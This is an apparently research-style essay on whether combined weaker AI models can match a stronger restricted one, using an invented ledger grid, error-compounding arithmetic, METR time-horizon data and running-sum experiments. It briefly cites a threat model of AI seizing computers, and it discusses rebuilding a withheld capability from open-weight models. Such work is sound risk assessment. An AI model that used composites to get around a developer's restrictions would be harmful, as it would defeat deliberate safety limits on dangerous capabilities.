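# Testing whether combined weaker AI models can match a stronger one as the models improve and the tasks lengthen

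## What the test asks and how it is laid out

A composite AI system does one task by combining several AI models, or several copies of one model. For example, one copy might plan a piece of software, others write the parts, and another check the result. Some people who study the risks of AI assume that a seriously harmful capability requires a single strong AI. Others assume that weaker AIs could supply it together, much as an engineering firm builds an aircraft that none of its employees could design alone.

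Researchers can test whether combined weaker models match a stronger one by building a composite from the weaker models, varying their capability and the length of the task, and comparing the composite's success with the stronger model's. As the weaker models improve, the composite's success might climb steadily towards the stronger model's or level off below it. On long tasks, it might fall to zero as small errors accumulate. Nearly all of this can be done on harmless tasks, though the results may not carry over to dangerous ones.

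Combined weaker models might match a stronger one on long tasks, because most of these tasks consist largely of short, ordinary steps, many of which a weak model can do. But an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and some steps may need an idea that a weak model cannot grasp, however many copies work on it. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is quantitative, and the practical consequences depend on the actual numbers.

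A developer may judge a new model too dangerous for general release and offer it only to a few trusted customers. This withholds the capability only if other people cannot rebuild it from the weaker models they already have, including open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and nobody can recall. If composites of weaker models match the strong model, the restriction at best delays access to the capability, for a period that depends on how fast the weaker models improve. If composites fail on long tasks, restricting the strongest models is most of what is needed to prevent harm, at least harm that takes long tasks to bring about. If combining models adds a great deal of capability, a laboratory that tests the safety of one model at a time will also underestimate what its customers can do.

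Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, leaned towards the second view in a 2018 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. He thought that when developers first built a very capable AI, the world would probably already be full of AI almost as good. In that world, he thought, a human-level system could not seize every computer on the internet, because much dumber systems would already have seized the easy ones. He was describing many competing systems, which is different from a composite that somebody assembles on purpose. In 2026 the argument became a practical one about AI models that find software flaws.

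### The terms, with a ledger as the example

Suppose a charity wants to reconcile a ledger of 250 entries with its bank statement. For each entry, somebody has to find the matching line, compare the amounts and carry forward a running difference. A mistake at entry 12 makes the running difference wrong at every later entry.

One entry is a *step*, the smallest unit of work that an examiner can mark right or wrong. *Step accuracy* is the probability of doing a step correctly, given a correct starting state. This condition is needed because a model may handle entry 13 properly and still write down a wrong figure inherited from entry 12. *Task length* is the number of dependent steps, here 250. Researchers also measure it as the time a skilled human needs, perhaps an afternoon for a bookkeeper. The two measures can rank tasks differently, since 250 simple entries may take less time than 20 complicated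 ones.

Ten copies of a small model could share the ledger, with 25 entries each. The whole arrangement is the *composite*, and each copy is a *component*. The *scaffold* is the code, prompts and tools that divide the work and pass it on. When a copy finishes its batch, it writes a note with the running difference and a list of entries it could not match, and the next copy starts from that note. This transfer is the *handoff*. If the note leaves out that entry 12 was a part-payment, the next copy has no way to recover that fact.

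The scaffold can also include a *verifier*, which accepts or rejects a component's output. The verifier can be a person, another model, or a short script that compares each batch's total with the bank's balance. Or the scaffold can give the same batch to five copies of the small model and keep the majority answer. This removes slips that differ from copy to copy, but not *shared errors*, which all the copies make. If the small model treats every refund as a payment, all five copies will give the same wrong figure.

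The *strong reference* is the single stronger model that receives the whole ledger and works through it alone. *Component strength* is how capable a component is on its own, measured either by a general index of model capability or by accuracy on actual ledger entries. The choice of measure can affect the results, because a model with a modest general score may be an excellent bookkeeper. A comparison has a *matched budget* if the composite and the strong reference are allowed the same amount of money, time or tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Without that condition, ten copies might win because they used ten times as much.

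### The grid and its three patterns

The design is a table with component strength down the side and task length across the top. Each cell gives separate success rates for the composite, one component working alone on the whole ledger, and the strong reference. Success means the entire ledger is correct. The percentages below are invented.

| Component strength | 10 entries | 50 entries | 250 entries |
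|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 82 / 60 / 98 | 36 / 8 / 90 | 1 / 0 / 61 |
| Middling | 93 / 82 / 98 | 70 / 36 / 90 | 17 / 1 / 61 |
| Fairly strong | 97 / 90 / 98 | 86 / 61 / 90 | 47 / 8 / 61 |

*Order in each cell: composite / one component alone / strong reference.*

The strong reference does not depend on the components, so its score is the same all the way down each column. The middle figure is the score of a lone component, included because it is a common mistake to credit the scaffold with something the component could do anyway. At bottom left, the composite scores 97, but a lone component already scores 90. At bottom right, the composite raises the score from 8 to 47, a much larger gain even though the final score is much lower.

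The composite's scores rise smoothly down the table, from 36 to 70 to 86 in the middle column, where the reference scores 90, and from 1 to 17 to 47 in the last column. A reader would expect slightly better components to close most of the remaining gap. The *50% horizon*, the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, summarizes each row in one number. It is a little under 250 entries for the composite in the bottom row and somewhat over 250 for the strong reference.

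A *plateau* would change the middle column to something like 36, 66, 68. The composite improves, then stalls 22 points below the reference. These figures alone would only suggest a plateau. To confirm it, a researcher has to rerun the stalled cell with more components or more attempts, such as twenty copies voting on each batch instead of five, and find that the score stays at about 68. Errors shared by the components would produce this result. A confirmed plateau would mean that the restricted model has some ability that adding more copies of the weaker model can't replace.

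A *collapse* shows up along the rows, where the composite's score falls much faster than the reference's as the tasks get longer. In the bottom row, for example, the composite might score 95, 52 and 3, while the reference falls only from 98 to 61. In this imaginary case, a single component working alone scores 61 and 8 at the two longer lengths, which is better than the composite, so the handoffs do more harm than dividing the work does good.

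The top row of the printed table also drops steeply, from 82 to 1, although the table as a whole rises smoothly. Weak components will fail on long tasks under almost any outcome. A collapse is local if the long-task column recovers as the components get stronger, as in 1, 17, 47, and general if it stays low, as in 1, 2, 3. The whole grid need not follow one pattern, since a composite could rise smoothly at 50 entries and stall at 250. In real results, with thirty ledgers per cell, chance alone can easily move a rate near one half by ten points, so telling the patterns apart takes statistical tests.

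### Christiano's threshold question

Christiano, by contrast, wanted combination to work. He hoped to train a powerful AI under the supervision of a team of slightly weaker ones, which requires the team to be smarter than its members. In *Capability amplification*, first posted in October 2016, he described the general problem as using a policy A, meaning any mapping from inputs to outputs, many times to implement a better policy, A⁺.

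His example is a question-answering system that cannot say whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. A user asks it how solubility is measured, then how much salt dissolves in a litre of water (360 grams) and how much sugar (2 kilograms), and concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. In this example, a human had to work out how to split the hard question into ones the system could answer.

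Because the procedure can be repeated, a policy C is *reachable* from A if A⁺ is at least as good as C, or if some policy B is reachable from A and C is reachable from B. The opposite is an *obstruction*, a division of all policies into a low set and a high set such that amplification cannot make any policy in the low set as good as any policy in the high set. When a single number measures the policies, an obstruction is a threshold on that number that amplification never carries a policy across.

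Component strength is a natural candidate for that number, and an obstruction would appear in the grid as a plateau. The plateau would be evidence of an obstruction but not proof, because an obstruction is specific to a particular way of combining models, and a better scaffold might overcome it.

In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano asked whether enough copies of a deliberately weak worker, able to respond only to the billion most common queries, would make "arbitrarily smart groups" or get stuck. If they would make such groups, then workers above some level of competence need only more copies and more time to become arbitrarily capable as a group. He made a large exception for problems that a group lacks the knowledge or expertise to solve, including some that a single person can solve. He thought these failures might be acceptable as long as the group learned to use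 outside information.

Two of Christiano's examples show different ways combination could fail. In the first, a person who has learned French from thousands of examples may be able to use that skill only on whole sentences. If the sentence is split among workers who each see a fragment, the translation gets worse, and at the extreme the group can only recommend a dictionary. In the second, people who each work for only one day and have never seen calculus must together write a textbook on general relativity. Perhaps none of them can understand the theory in a day, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people who must still write correct sentences about it. Christiano called this a hard problem.

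The grid can roughly distinguish these failures. In the translation case, the component has the skill but can't use it when the work is split, so one component alone should beat the composite even on short tasks. In the textbook case, the component also fails alone, and adding copies doesn't help.

The size of the gap between the components and the strong model also matters. In the 2018 interview, Christiano imagined 20 agents overseeing one that was only very slightly smarter, a single small training update ahead of them, and he still described whether they could manage it as an open question. The gap is far larger in a test that compares combined small models with a leading one. His definition also allows "a huge amount of computation and time", so a composite could pass his test but be so expensive to run that restricting the strong model would still stop nearly everyone.

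### The relay experiment

An early attempt at this with people was a game called relay programming. As first proposed, the game gives a team a hard programming problem, such as finding the smallest cube number for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. The first player has ten minutes, including the time it takes to write the email that the second player will receive. Fresh players continue until someone solves the problem. A sensible first player might spend the ten minutes writing a list of tasks at the top of the email: look into approach A and summarise how promising it is, do the same for B, then read the summaries and pursue the better one.

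The game turns a philosophical question into two measurable ones: how much slower the relay is than one person working straight through, and how that slowdown changes with the length of a turn. The relay looks hopeless with ten-second turns but fairly comfortable with two-week turns. In a composite of AI models, turn length corresponds to the size of the batch that each component receives.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, 2020) describes relays that Ought, a non-profit that works on AI alignment, ran on mathematics problems. Ought was studying *factored cognition*, the idea that people or machines can do difficult thinking in small pieces, each done with little view of the whole. The groups did not find the problems easy. In the discussion of the post, Goldhaber said he could not say why, and that the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams and the software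 could all have contributed. He saw little to conclude about the larger scientific question.

That result is weak evidence for either side of the dispute, but it shows that a failure alone is not enough to identify its cause. A relay of AI models may fail because the components are too weak or because the scaffold is bad. Running the same scaffold with stronger components, and running one component without the scaffold, helps narrow down the cause.

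Goldhaber also found that new players landed in a huge document with little context and did not know where to look. At first, people pushed the problem as far as they could and left haphazard notes. Over time, they developed a shorthand and shared strategies. He came away wanting software that hides whatever the next player does not need, and he got into the habit of deciding first what each subtask must return to whoever asked for it. The early relays therefore partly measured inexperience at handing off work. A composite with a first-draft scaffold has the same handicap, so its failures are little evidence of what the same components could do with a better scaffold.

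## Predicting the curve before running anything

A researcher who knows how accurately a component does one step can estimate the success curve for the whole task with simple arithmetic. If the component handles each ledger entry correctly with probability p, it gets the first two right with probability p × p and all L of them right with probability p^L. This assumes that p stays the same throughout, that errors are independent, and that nobody corrects mistakes, so a single error makes the whole ledger wrong.

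The formula also gives a horizon, the length of the longest task that the component completes at a required success rate s. Setting p^L equal to s and taking logarithms gives L = ln(s)/ln(p). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result from the same assumptions.

| Step accuracy p | Success over 100 steps | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
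| 0.9 | 0.003% | 2 steps | 7 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 22 steps | 69 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 223 steps | 693 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point but makes the horizon ten times as long, because the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. The 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

Each doubling of the horizon therefore requires a smaller gain in step accuracy than the one before. Going from 8 steps to 16 requires about four percentage points, while going from 64 to 128 requires about half a point. A benchmark of single steps would show progress slowing even while the length of task a model could complete kept doubling. Sinha and colleagues call this the illusion of diminishing returns.

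The invented ledger table in the previous section follows this formula. Its components, run alone, have step accuracies of 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99, and its strong reference has 0.998. The composite in the bottom row uses components with a step accuracy of 0.99 but scores as if it had 0.997, so its scaffold must be removing seven of every ten errors. It would have to remove eight to match the reference. In general, if the components err at rate e and the reference at rate f, the scaffold has to remove a share 1 − f/e of the errors, and add none of its own, for the composite to match the reference.

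The same figures show how a small, steady disadvantage affects long tasks. At 10 entries the composite scores 97 against the reference's 98. At 250 it scores 47 against 61, and at 1,000 it would score 5 against 14. The composite has no additional weakness at 1,000 entries. Its horizon is two-thirds of the reference's at every success threshold, including 50% and 80%. Because the formula already predicts some widening of the relative gap, a test for collapse needs to compare the results with this baseline.

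### How precisely to measure a step

Someone still has to measure p, and the formula magnifies any error in that measurement. Suppose a component gets 990 out of 1,000 test entries right. The usual 95% margin is about 0.6 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 98.4% to 99.6%. Those two values predict success rates of 20% and 67% over 100 steps, and 50% horizons of 43 and 173 steps.

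The estimate from 1,000 trials rests on only ten errors, and another thousand entries could easily have produced four or sixteen. With 10,000 trials, the predicted success at 100 steps narrows to between 30% and 45%. A component with an accuracy of 0.999 makes errors a tenth as often, so estimating its error rate with the same relative precision takes 100,000 trials. That is practical if a script marks the entries, but not if an accountant does. Either way, the prediction is a band on the graph, and a composite whose success rate falls anywhere inside that band matches the prediction.

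The test entries should also come from all parts of the task. A thousand trials of the first entry in a ledger can accurately estimate accuracy on first entries, but not on entry 200.

### A half-life for AI agents

If published results could replace these trials, they would save a great deal of work. Most of these results measure task length as the time a skilled human needs. The main source is METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve of success rate against human time, then reads off the 50% and 80% horizons, which are the task lengths at which the curve predicts those success rates.

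In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord applied the idea of constant step accuracy to these data. He proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured by how long the task takes a human. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Only the total time matters, so an hour of work can be treated as one task or as six ten-minute pieces.

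Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading model of early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes on METR's original suite of tasks. On Ord's account, this amounts to an accuracy of about 0.988 per minute. The horizon then shrinks sharply as the required reliability rises. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon is about a seventieth, and each additional nine of reliability divides it by ten.

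He found that the exponential curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. Later tests on tasks of controlled length lend the idea some support. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared steady geometric decay (the p^L formula) with a straight-line decline and a sharp threshold. Geometric decay fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success held up and then dropped sharply at some length. The good fit of geometric decay is not strong evidence that the failure rate was exactly constant, because neither alternative can fit a rate that drifts slightly up or down. The steepness of the decline also depended on the kind of task almost as much as on the model, so a researcher can't measure p on one kind of task and use it for another.

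Ord's proposal can be checked without knowing the half-life, because a constant failure rate always makes the 80% horizon ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, found a general shortfall, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, or a ratio between 0.17 and 0.25.

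The constant-rate prediction was off by much more for Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model from Anthropic. On METR's original suite, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09, whereas a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at about 93 minutes.

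Some of this may be an artefact of measurement. The 95% interval for the longer figure ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, although even its lower end implies an 80% horizon of 35 minutes. More seriously, METR (2026) cautioned in a January note on the limits of its method that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate. The fitted curve has two parameters, position and slope, and the slope alone fixes the ratio between the two horizons.

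A few unexpected failures on easy tasks can flatten that slope. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to a little over 0.2.

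Errors in the human times probably lower the ratio too. METR reported that reasonable alternative curves cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. Together, those extremes would raise Opus 4.6's ratio to about 0.3, close to the constant-rate value, though a single curve might not produce both. So the ratio for any one model is weak evidence against Ord. It is stronger evidence that so many models fall below the constant-rate value, but the same distortions affect all of them, so this evidence is weaker than it looks.

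### Easy and hard tasks in one average

The ratio might also come out low even if the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks at every length are easy, with a half-life of ten hours for the agent, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. Each kind alone has a ratio of 0.32. Averaged together, they give 80% success at 38 minutes and 50% success at 2 hours 36 minutes, a ratio of about 0.24.

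The hard tasks bring average success below 80% early on. By two or three hours the agent fails most of them, but the easy tasks keep the average up for a long time afterwards. The agent therefore looks more reliable on the combined curve the longer it works, even though its failure rate on each task stays constant. A wider spread in difficulty lowers the ratio.

Ord pointed out this effect in a footnote to the original paper, and METR's results suggest it is large. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task about six times. If GPT-5 had had an even chance of success on every task in that range, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of the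 tasks.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that, for the type of curve METR fits, a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can reproduce any ratio up to a maximum of one quarter. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 is well within that range. The ratio test can therefore rule out a single half-life for all tasks, the simplest version of Ord's proposal, but not a separate half-life for each task.

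A composite faces the same problem on a smaller scale. If a small model gets 99% of ledger entries right on average, but some ledgers are full of part-payments and others have none, p^L with p = 0.99 will be too pessimistic about long ledgers, because the average of the success rates is higher than the success rate at the average accuracy. If the model's accuracy is 0.999 on half the ledgers and 0.981 on the other half, the average is still 0.99, for which the formula predicts 8% success at 250 entries. The actual rate would be about 39%, nearly all of it from the first half. It is therefore better to estimate p separately for each kind of ledger.

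### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

Ord had described his own results as "merely suggestive" and asked for a proper statistical comparison. He did not know whether they would hold on other tasks, and he never claimed that the rate was precisely constant. He had also noticed that human success fell more slowly than a constant rate allows. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still over 20% of the time at 12 hours. (He put the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours at 6.25%. It should be 0.4%, since 12 hours is eight half-lives, which makes his point stronger.)

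Hamilton (2026) did part of the comparison by fitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard way to model how long things last. Its shape parameter, κ, is 1 when the failure rate is constant, below 1 when the rate falls as the task goes on, and above 1 when it rises. κ was below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton considered this encouraging for long tasks, since an agent that has survived the early part would be less likely to fail later. He also warned that the time a task takes humans is nearly inseparable from its difficulty in the data, and his curve fitted no better overall than METR's.

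In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that AI agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", the hazard rate being the chance of failing in the next moment. He was persuaded because κ, the Weibull shape parameter, was below 1 for every model, which means the hazard rate falls as a task goes on. He was puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose κ was similar to that of other models. A Weibull curve needs a κ of about 0.48 to produce Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09, and that κ is noticeably nearer the human value.

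But a mixture of easy and hard tasks also produces a κ below 1. Zhao shows that the fitted curve alone can't reveal whether the failure rate within each task falls, stays constant or rises, and proposes using repeated runs instead. If the rate is constant, two separate runs of a one-hour task are as likely to both succeed as one run of a two-hour task, because the total exposure to failure is two hours either way. This holds for any mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at both lengths. If the rate falls during a task, the second hour is safer than the first, so a single task must be longer than two hours to be as risky as the pair of runs. If the rate rises, a task shorter than two hours is as risky as the pair.

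In METR's data, this test found no model for which the evidence clearly favoured a falling failure rate. For the five strongest models on the original suite, the evidence favoured a rising one. The newer suite was less conclusive, and when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed completing, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared for all ten of the strongest models. The analysis also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. But the same figures would result if longer tasks were harder for AI minute for minute. I conclude only that there is currently no good reason to expect a composite's components to become more reliable as they work.

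Zhao suggests settling the matter by running the same task many times at each of several lengths. The ledger grid is already designed this way, with 10, 50 and 250 entries of the same kind, so its results would not depend on how human time relates to difficulty.

When predicting a composite, the dispute matters most at the short end of the curve, because a scaffold splits a task into small pieces, nearly all of which must be done correctly. If a component has a 50% horizon of one hour, the longest piece it can do with 99% reliability is 52 seconds under a constant failure rate, but 3 seconds under a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6. Ord called such 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason. METR estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Published horizons are therefore a poor substitute for testing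 the component on the actual steps.

### Where real failures depart from the formula

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long tasks and judged independent compounding of errors to be "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". A null model gives the curve to expect if no other effect is present. They found no tested theory to replace it. Only about a hundred of the papers dealt with theory, limits and safety, so their conclusion reflects the small amount of research as well as the complexity of the subject.

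Unlike the other departures from the predicted curve, recovering from errors helps. If a component or its scaffold corrects half of all errors immediately, a step accuracy of 0.99 works like 0.995, and the 50% horizon doubles from 69 steps to 138. Immediate corrections don't change the shape of the curve, but later ones can, as when a component reaches the end of a ledger, sees that the total is wrong and goes back to look for the cause. Kwa and colleagues read the transcripts of failed runs and found that newer models were markedly better at adapting to their mistakes, while an older one tended to repeat the action that had failed.

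Error rates can also rise during a task. Sinha and colleagues measured this on a simple running-sum task and traced part of the rise to models making more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Even a slow rise greatly lowers the success rate on long tasks. If the error rate starts at 1% and grows by 0.01 percentage points with each entry, the success rate is 22% at 100 entries and 0.3% at 250. With a constant 1% error rate, it would be 37% at 100 entries and 8% at 250.

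Dividing the work could help here even without checking. If ten fresh copies take 25 entries each, and each starts again at a 1% error rate, success at 250 entries rises back to about 6%. This assumes perfect handoffs. If a handoff note contains old mistakes, the next copy might also inherit the higher error rate.

Failures may instead cluster at one stage, as they did in an analysis of 16,758 recorded runs cited by Chen and colleagues. Suppose a ledger has one awkward currency conversion that the component gets right half the time, and ordinary entries that it gets right 99.9% of the time. The component completes 50% of ten-entry ledgers and 39% of 250-entry ones, so length hardly matters. Someone who averaged the step accuracy over the ten-entry ledgers would get about 0.95 and predict almost no success at 250 entries. Better accuracy on the ordinary entries would never raise the completion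 rate above 50%. This example illustrates the worry that some steps need an idea beyond a weak model's capability.

Some runs fail in ways that a per-step accuracy cannot describe. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an AI agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs with what Chen and colleagues call a "meltdown", from which it rarely recovered. The meltdowns showed no clear link to the model running out of room for text. Another study in the survey found measurable signs of strain in coding runs before they failed, which independent errors would not produce. If a composite's components behave like this, its success will depend largely on whether the scaffold notices a derailed component and replaces it, and even a thousand tests of single steps would not reveal the problem.

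## Choosing tasks and making them longer

Tests of single steps can miss failures that occur in long runs, so researchers also need long tasks. They can create these by repeating the same kind of step, for example by extending a ledger from 10 entries to 250. They can also collect natural tasks, such as programming jobs, and sort them by how long a skilled person takes to complete them.

One way to lengthen a task is to repeat the same kind of step, such as recording an entry in a ledger. Entry 200 takes the same skill as entry 2, so a weaker model that handles short ledgers almost perfectly but fails on long ones doesn't lack the skill. Either its small errors add up, or it gets worse as it works for longer. The drawback is that a ledger never requires a new idea. Combined weaker models could match the stronger one on ledgers of every length, and we still wouldn't know whether they could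 design a database.

Natural tasks contain such steps, but longer ones usually contain more of them. An eight-hour programming job, for example, may need an overall design that no one-hour job needs. If a composite succeeds less often on longer natural tasks, the cause may be accumulated errors or a missing ability. Better checking could remove the errors but could not supply the ability.

The kind of work can affect success more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's coding agents on its own research tasks. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight, a difference of 11 points. Success varied more across kinds of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. If the long tasks in a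 test included more serving code and less monitoring than the short ones, success would drop for reasons unrelated to length.

It makes sense to start with tasks that repeat the same step, which show how fast errors accumulate, and then check whether performance on natural tasks is worse than that rate predicts.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues ran the most careful test of the repeated kind. They wanted to separate *execution*, or carrying out a plan, from making the plan and from having the knowledge each step requires. Earlier studies had found that models failed when simple puzzles got longer, and some researchers concluded that the models could not reason. Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models knew what to do but made mistakes while doing it.

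In their task, a model receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter English words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the experimenters name a word, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The experimenters supply the plan (the named words) and the knowledge (the dictionary), so the model only has to execute. The numbers cover a wide range so that a second mistake will rarely cancel the first.

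They gave this task to two families of open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma3. The Qwen3 models had 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, whose count is a rough measure of its size), and the Gemma3 models had 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each model did 100 runs and had to answer without writing out any working.

All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But even for the best model, the largest Qwen3, more than half of the runs contained a mistake within 15 turns. Its accuracy must therefore have averaged at most about 95.5% per turn. At a constant 99%, it would have taken 69 turns for half of the runs to contain a mistake.

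Larger models clearly lasted longer, although the models were almost equally accurate on the first step. Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of the gains shrinking, but they had at most four sizes from one family, so they did not fit a formula to the trend. Someone choosing components by first-step accuracy would have rated most of these models as equal.

The models struggled mainly with keeping track of the total. They stayed close to perfect over long runs when they only had to look up a word or only had to add two numbers. When they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, their accuracy slowly declined, and having to look up the numbers as well was harder still. A researcher who measures accuracy only on separate parts of a step could therefore greatly overestimate accuracy on the whole step.

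The same study also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. Among models that reason in writing before they answer, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These scores are from 2025, each is based on only 20 to 50 runs, and they are a poor guide to today's leading models. But they show how quickly a fixed length becomes too easy. On a test that stopped at 100 additions, all four reasoning models would have succeeded at least 80% of the time, even though GPT-5 could do about 18 times as many additions as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

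A model that can run code would solve this task at any length with a one-line program. The experimenter therefore has to prevent every system in the comparison from running code, or choose steps that take some judgement, such as deciding whether a vague bank reference matches an invoice.

### Self-conditioning

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the runs went on. Either the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

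Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting value, so long text alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the record rose. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after seeing its own. One plausible reason is that developers train language models largely to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

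Increasing model size solved only part of the problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns contained no errors, but they too got worse as the errors in that record increased.

Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. These models had learned to think, or reason at length before each answer, through reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards correct results. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training may have made them less prone to continue a pattern. A simpler possible reason is that the setup deleted their earlier reasoning from the record, and they worked out each turn without referring back to old answers. Asking Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. In the abstract of the conference version, Sinha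 and colleagues make the milder claim that thinking models "self-condition less".

Self-conditioning cannot explain why the models fell below 50% so early. A run counts as successful only until its first mistake, and before then the text contains none of the model's own mistakes. The effect matters when a system continues after an error and tries to recover, as a composite with a verifier does. If the verifier corrects the total at entry 12 but leaves the wrong figures in the text, the component may do worse on later entries.

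Gemma3 12B kept going for longer when the experimenters let it see only its most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. Removing old text is easy in a running sum, because the next step needs only the current total. But in a task where a decision from the first hour still matters in the fifth, deleting old text may also delete that decision.

Asking the models to check their own work was less effective. Gemma3 models that recalculated the history at every turn did better at first, then ran out of room for text and failed more sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

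Weaker evidence suggests that something similar happens in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks for AI agents and looked for runs in which the agent repeated earlier mistakes until it went off course. They found this pattern in roughly 20% of failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). Nobody manipulated the record in these runs, so an agent may have repeated a mistake simply because it lacked the ability to avoid it.

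### Copies of a small model did not replace a large one

Sinha and colleagues also used the running sum for an early, narrow test of combining answers. They suspected that large models are more reliable because they contain several internal routes to the same answer, which average out errors. If so, combining many answers from a small model might imitate a large one. They had Gemma3 12B answer several times at each turn, without reasoning step by step, and kept the majority answer. They drew enough answers to use as many tokens as the same model would have used with step-by-step reasoning.

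The vote improved results only slightly. The model was still less reliable than a larger one without thinking, and the vote fell far short of step-by-step reasoning with the same number of tokens.

If the errors had been independent, voting should have worked very well on single additions. If a model is wrong on 5% of turns, a majority of five independent answers would be wrong about 0.1% of the time, and the 50% horizon would grow from about 14 turns to nearly 600. The actual improvement was tiny, which suggests that the samples mostly shared their errors, as copies of one model easily might.

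Sinha and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It comes from one 2025 model and one way of combining answers, with no division of the work and no outside check. It still counts against the idea that extra copies of a model are a general substitute for a stronger one.

### Which steps depend on which

Two 250-step tasks can differ quite a bit in length for a composite, depending on how much each step relies on earlier ones. According to METR, a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a problem that only makes sense to someone who knows what has already been tried.

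The running sum lies between these cases. A single model that receives the words one at a time has to add them in order. But a composite that has the whole list can give 25 numbers to each of ten components and then add the ten subtotals. This shortens the longest chain of dependent additions from about 250 to about 35.

Sinha and colleagues noticed a related weakness in their single-turn test, since a model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel internally. They repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices (small square tables of numbers), which are harder to shortcut. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could multiply many more with it. However, this version is no more sequential than the sum for a composite. One component can multiply the first half of the chain and another the second half, because (A × B) × (C × D)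 gives the same result as multiplying from left to right.

To force the work into sequence, the experimenter can make each result determine the next step. In a ledger, the running difference might determine which bank account the next entry belongs to. A component that starts at entry 126 then cannot do useful work until it has the result of entry 125.

A composite can legitimately split a task that is divisible, but its success on that task is poor evidence about debugging, so the researcher should report the task's dependencies along with the score. Useful facts include the total number of steps, the longest chain in which each step needs the previous result, how much information later steps need from earlier ones, and whether an early mistake ruins the whole result or only its own entry.

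It also helps to report how much work the model received in each turn. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many they put in each turn. Qwen3 32B did worse with many small turns, Gemma3 12B did worst in the middle of the range, and no number of additions per turn was best for both model families.

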